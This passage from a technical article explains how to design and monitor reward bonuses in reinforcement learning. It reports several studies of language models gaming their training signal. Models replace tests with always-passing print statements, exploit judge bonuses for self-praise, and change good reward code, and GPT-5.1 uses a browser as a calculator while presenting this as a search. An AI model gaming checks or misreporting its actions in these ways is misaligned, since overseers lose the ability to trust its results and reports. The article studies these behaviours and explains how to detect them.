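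When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, rather than only to correct ones, test accuracy fell sharply and responses became much longer, because long, rambling text earns a larger diversity bonus. A length penalty shortened the responses but did not restore accuracy.

With the gate, a 7-billion-parameter model trained using both diversity measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% using GRPO without the bonus. On three tests from other fields, the averages were 58.8% with the bonus and 55.2% without it. DIVER also helped when the model had 32 attempts per problem. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, the model solved an average of 48.9% with DIVER and 42.2% with GRPO alone, a difference of two problems.

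### Step signals from a proof checker

Learned step scores can be wrong, and a model trained on them may learn to exploit the errors. In formal mathematics, a program can check the steps instead. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and its basic steps are commands called tactics. Lean accepts or rejects a whole proof and also reports which tactics contain errors.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into a bonus. In an accepted proof, every tactic earns 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error earns −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it earn −0.1. The method subtracts the group's success rate from these numbers and adds the result to the usual GRPO credit, but only at the first token (a word or word fragment) of each tactic. That token is normally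 the name of the command, which determines the approach.

A sound tactic in a failed proof has a negative score, so a model can't profit from padding a hopeless proof with harmless steps. The bonus also never favours a tactic that makes success less likely. If a sound tactic leads to an accepted proof with probability p, its expected score is

p − 0.05(1 − p) = 1.05p − 0.05

The bonus for a sound tactic rises with p, so sound tactics are ranked by their chance of success under the current model. A faulty tactic has no chance of success and scores −0.1, below every sound one. The bonus therefore ranks two tactics in the same order as the task reward whenever the task reward ranks one above the other. When neither a sound tactic nor a faulty one can lead to a proof, the sound one still gets the higher bonus.

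Kim and Yun interpret the scheme as approximating a potential-based bonus, with the chance of completing the proof as the potential. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover the scheme, because a tactic's score depends on whether later tactics succeed. The scheme's agreement with the task reward comes instead from the scores themselves.

A group of eight attempts with two accepted proofs shows how large the signals are. These are the credits at the first token of a tactic:

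| Tactic | From the outcome | From the tactic score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | 1.73 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| Before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Sound and faulty tactics in a rejected proof differ by only 0.05. Most of the added credit repeats the outcome of the whole proof and concentrates it on the first token. The step information matters more when all eight attempts fail, because the outcome then gives no positive or negative credit, while the tactic scores still discourage faulty tactics twice as strongly as sound ones.

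The table gives the share of problems that STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved within 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F and ProofNet are standard sets of formal problems.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Outcome only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Outcome and tactics, equal penalties | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
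| Outcome and tactics, larger penalty from the first error | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

The full method did at least as well as outcome-only training in every column, but the gains are small. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, the gain was 1.3 percentage points, or about three problems out of 244. Most of the gain on MiniF2F remained with equal penalties, which don't teach the model which tactics in a failed proof were faulty. The separate penalties mattered more on ProofNet.

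Results also depended on how Kim and Yun assigned credit to tactics. Success on MiniF2F with 64 attempts fell from 59.2% to 57.8% when they spread each tactic's credit over all its tokens, and to 58.2% when they stopped counting the tactics after the first error as faulty. They also tried crediting each tactic with the scores of all later ones, as ordinary returns do, but this made training unstable.

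### An exploit in a released product

These experiments used research models with at most 9 billion parameters, but exploits of a training reward also appear in released products. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI classes the behavior as reward hacking but does not say there which reward led to it, so the case isn't evidence against step-level bonuses specifically.

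The habit persisted in a later model, GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had the model answer real past conversations to forecast how often the habit would occur. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns but measured 35.2 after release. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the released product, and suspect the main one was a different pipeline for generating the responses.

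## Testing whether the bonus is being exploited

A deliberately added bonus is easier to test than an unexpected habit like calculator hacking, because the designer can compute the bonus separately from the task reward before, during and after training.

In an invented example, a robot has to pick up a parcel and carry it to a door ten steps away. Delivery gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. Picking up the parcel gives a bonus of 0.5, and putting it down has no penalty. Episodes otherwise end after 100 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

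### Before training

A designer can run some tests without an agent, by writing down two episodes that everyone would rank the same way and comparing the total reward for each. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with nine published reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. In one episode the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues also examined eight papers whose rewards included a bonus, none of which separated the bonus from the task reward.

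The next step is to look for loops that pay. Suppose a loop takes k steps, returns the agent to the same state and earns a discounted reward of b, with the weight included. If finishing from that state is worth G, one trip around the loop delays G by k steps. The loop therefore pays if

b > (1 − γᵏ) · G

In the parcel example, the robot can put the parcel down and pick it up again in two steps, which earns a discounted bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Delivery from ten steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁹ = 9.14, and the two-step delay reduces this value by 0.0199 × 9.14 = 0.18. The robot therefore gains more from the loop than it loses from the delay. A bonus of 0.15 would have avoided the problem.

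In a small environment, a program can list every loop of up to a few steps. In a large one, it can record episodes from a random agent and find moments when the agent returns to nearly the same state. If the bonus is potential-based, its discounted sum b over any k-step loop from s back to s should satisfy b / (1 − γᵏ) = −Φ(s). Any other result means the code is wrong.

The program should also list every way an episode can end, including failures and time limits, and print the reward on the last step for each one. This shows whether a potential is non-zero where it should be zero.

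The robot can pick up the parcel at most every second step, so over 100 steps it can collect a discounted bonus return of at most 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99²) = 15.9, which is more than a delivery can earn.

Finally, the designer can solve a small version of the task exactly with value iteration, which starts every state's value at zero and applies the Bellman equation until the values stop changing. The designer does this once with the task reward alone and once with the bonus added, then compares the task returns of the two resulting policies. If the policy computed with the bonus has a lower task return, the bonus has changed the best policy for the worse.

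The small version can have a smaller room, but it should keep the real rewards and discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, the agent would gain 0.45 from the parcel loop and lose 0.74 from the delay, so the faulty bonus would pass the test. Even with the right γ, the test may miss loops that exist only in the full environment.

### During training

The log should record the task return and the weighted bonus return separately, along with the episode length, how each episode ended and how often the agent repeated itself. If the bonus is potential-based, there is a bug if the discounted bonus return of finished episodes from the same start state trends up or down during training.

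In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions or answer health questions. One judge model scored each response against a rubric (a list of criteria), and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature. The combined score kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

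They dated the start of the exploitation by a large gap between the sum and the rubric score, and by a high share of top-scoring responses with the feature. Both signals measure how much the model uses the bonus, which was enough here because the feature had no value. A useful bonus also produces a growing gap, so the designer of a real bonus also has to check how the task return changes.

A model can still learn to exploit a bonus that correlates with success early in training. On the instruction task, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses during the first 60 steps, but the model began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good responses, and the model began exploiting it only at step 478.

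Held-out tests confirmed the damage, with one exception. On a test of instruction following, the three models that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus and 31.7 for the untrained model. The three also scored lower than the model trained without the bonus on WritingBench, a general writing benchmark. But two of them scored higher than that model on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's AI judge gives higher scores for some of the habits the models had learned.

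The start of exploitation is much harder to find from the sum of the task reward and the bonus alone. Monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed exploitation in three of six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late responses detected it in all six, and its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps. Logging the task reward and the bonus separately avoids most of this work.

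If computing the task reward at every step is impractical, the designer can compute it at intervals. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models with one judge and had three stronger judges rescore the models' responses to a fixed set of prompts every 25 steps (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated when to stop. With a weak training judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.

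### Why a clean start proves little

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models programming problems and permission to edit the tests. For about the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their code failed the new versions too. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed, and from then on they mostly cheated. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. An inspection at step 20 would have found mostly honest attempts.

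Successful cheating began sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions counted in each update. Designers usually add a bonus because the task reward is rare, so they should expect the same risk.

A model that doesn't exploit the bonus in a pilot run may still do so in a full run with different settings. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting model began to cheat at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the training problems and the number of responses sampled.

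Monitoring should also continue after the task return levels off. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to pass tests that the models could edit, and used a separate check of the arithmetic only for monitoring. Some models started cheating after their scores on that check had stopped improving.

The model itself may show an earlier warning sign. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) probed whether a model could tell which solutions were correct, which ones the tests would accept, and how to exploit the difference. This ability emerged before sustained cheating, and its measured level predicted when cheating would start and how severe it would be.

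### An invented log

The figures below are invented. They show two training runs of the parcel robot, with undiscounted returns averaged over 100 episodes.

| Run | Training steps | Task return | Bonus return | Shaped return | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 97 |
| A | 0.5 million | 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 71 |
| A | 1.0 million | 6.1 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 58 |
| A | 1.5 million | 3.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 81 |
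| A | 2.0 million | 0.9 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 97 |
| B | 0.1 million | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| B | 0.5 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 99 |
| B | 1.0 million | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 98 |
| B | 1.5 million | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 87 |
| B | 2.0 million | 5.6 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 64 |

In run A, the shaped return rises by half between 1.0 and 1.5 million steps, while the share of successful deliveries falls from 61% to 38%. Each percentage is based on 100 episodes, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points and the fall is unlikely to be noise. A designer who kept the agent with the highest shaped return would choose the last one, which delivers 9% of its parcels.

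At one million steps, the robot in run B has learned to pick up the parcel but is still learning to find the door, so it earns more from the bonus than from deliveries. This makes run B look worse for a long time, but its bonus never exceeds 0.5, the amount an agent earns when it does the task properly and picks up the parcel once.

Run A passes 0.5 at one million steps, when its bonus return is 1.1 and its task return is still at its highest. The robot is already picking up the parcel more than twice per episode. To get a comparable figure for a real task, the designer can measure the bonus return on a few demonstrations or known correct solutions. A bonus return well above that level during training is a reason to watch some episodes, even if the task return is still rising.

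A fixed alarm for a high shaped return with a low success rate is less dependable. Such an alarm, used by Wang, Tang and colleagues, probably led a language model to change good reward code. They also varied the length of the test run before each revision. On the KeyCorridor task, average success after revision was 49% with test runs of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. Each figure comes from only three runs, but it makes sense to give an agent that learns slowly at first more time before changing its bonus.

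### After training

The designer should judge the finished agent on the task reward alone, in new episodes and with any random exploration switched off. If the agent could tamper with the measurement during training, the final evaluation should prevent this. Wu and Tang measured how often their models cheated when the models could edit the tests, then measured programming skill with the tests locked.

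Another test is to continue training two copies of the agent, one with the bonus and one without. The copy that keeps the bonus shows the effect of extra training alone. If the task return soon rises more in the copy without the bonus, the bonus was probably holding the agent back. A brief fall right after the bonus is removed may only mean that the critic has to unlearn it. If removing the bonus makes no difference, the bonus may have been harmless, or the agent's habit may be too strong to unlearn. Repeating the test from an earlier checkpoint, such as run A at one million steps, can help distinguish these two explanations.

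The last comparison is with an agent trained without the bonus from the start. It should get as many training steps as the whole process of designing the bonus used, including test runs. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, Wang, Tang and colleagues' original repair loop reached an average return of 525 using 1,600 episodes in total. Agents without generated reward code reached 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. On DoorKey 8×8, by contrast, extra training raised the success rate without a bonus to only 4.7%, compared with 97.6% for the repair loop.

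Both agents also need the same tuning effort. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) explains that good settings for the learning algorithm and a good reward depend on each other. If the designer tries twenty combinations of bonus weight and learning rate, the agent without a bonus should get twenty trials too. If the trials use different discount factors, the final comparison should use success rates or undiscounted task returns.

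### Controls for a learned or changing bonus

A learned bonus that beats no bonus may still be more complicated than necessary. Bahrpeyma proposes several controls for studies of such bonuses, as a standard for future work. Each omission leaves a different claim unsupported:

| Control | Claim that lacks support without it |
|---|---|
| No bonus | The bonus caused the improvement |
| Best fixed potential | The task needs a bonus that changes during training |
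| Learned bonus with its updates frozen | The updates helped, as well as the information already in the bonus |
| Deliberately wrong bonus | The method tolerates bad guidance |
| Equal tuning effort | The method did better because of its design |
| Task return throughout training | A rise in the bonus reflected progress on the task |

The result of the frozen control depends on when the designer freezes the bonus. A network frozen before it has learned anything is easy to exploit, so a snapshot from midway through training is a fairer test. Freezing a count-based exploration bonus also stops it from shrinking with repeated visits, so the agent can get stuck in places it would otherwise have left.

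A deliberately wrong bonus should mislead in a plausible way, for example by rewarding steps towards a dead end. It can also be used to test the monitoring. If the designer adds a bonus with a known loophole and the log shows nothing unusual, the log is missing something.

### Symptoms and first checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes get longer | Bonus is positive on most steps, or end states have a negative potential | Compare the shaped returns of finishing and stalling just before the end |
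| Agent repeats a loop | Undoing progress costs nothing | Compare the loop's reward with the cost of the delay |
| Episodes end early, often in failure | Bonus is negative on most steps, or failure states have a positive potential | Group episodes by how they ended and compare the last rewards |
| Solutions contain empty or repeated steps | Step scores add up, as in the padded mathematics solutions | Add an empty step to a finished solution and score it again |
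| Return jumps right after a bonus update | Scale of the bonus changed, but the behaviour did not | Score the same saved episodes with the old and new bonus |

### When the task reward is wrong

All these tests rely on the task reward being correct. If it is flawed, as with the hallucinated oracle, the task return and the bonus return can both rise while the intended result gets worse. For example, the parcel robot might learn to throw parcels at the door. It would make more deliveries but damage the contents, which only someone who opened the parcels would notice.

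Mahmoud and colleagues measured a failure of this kind. They trained a model on medical questions using a strong judge, whose scores closely followed those of three reference judges. The reference judges preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In the rubrics they analysed, about 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

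The rubric was incomplete, so a better judge would not have solved this problem. An independent measure therefore has to assess something the task reward does not, such as whether a doctor would send the answer to a patient. The designer should choose this measure before training and keep it out of the reward and checkpoint selection so that it stays independent.
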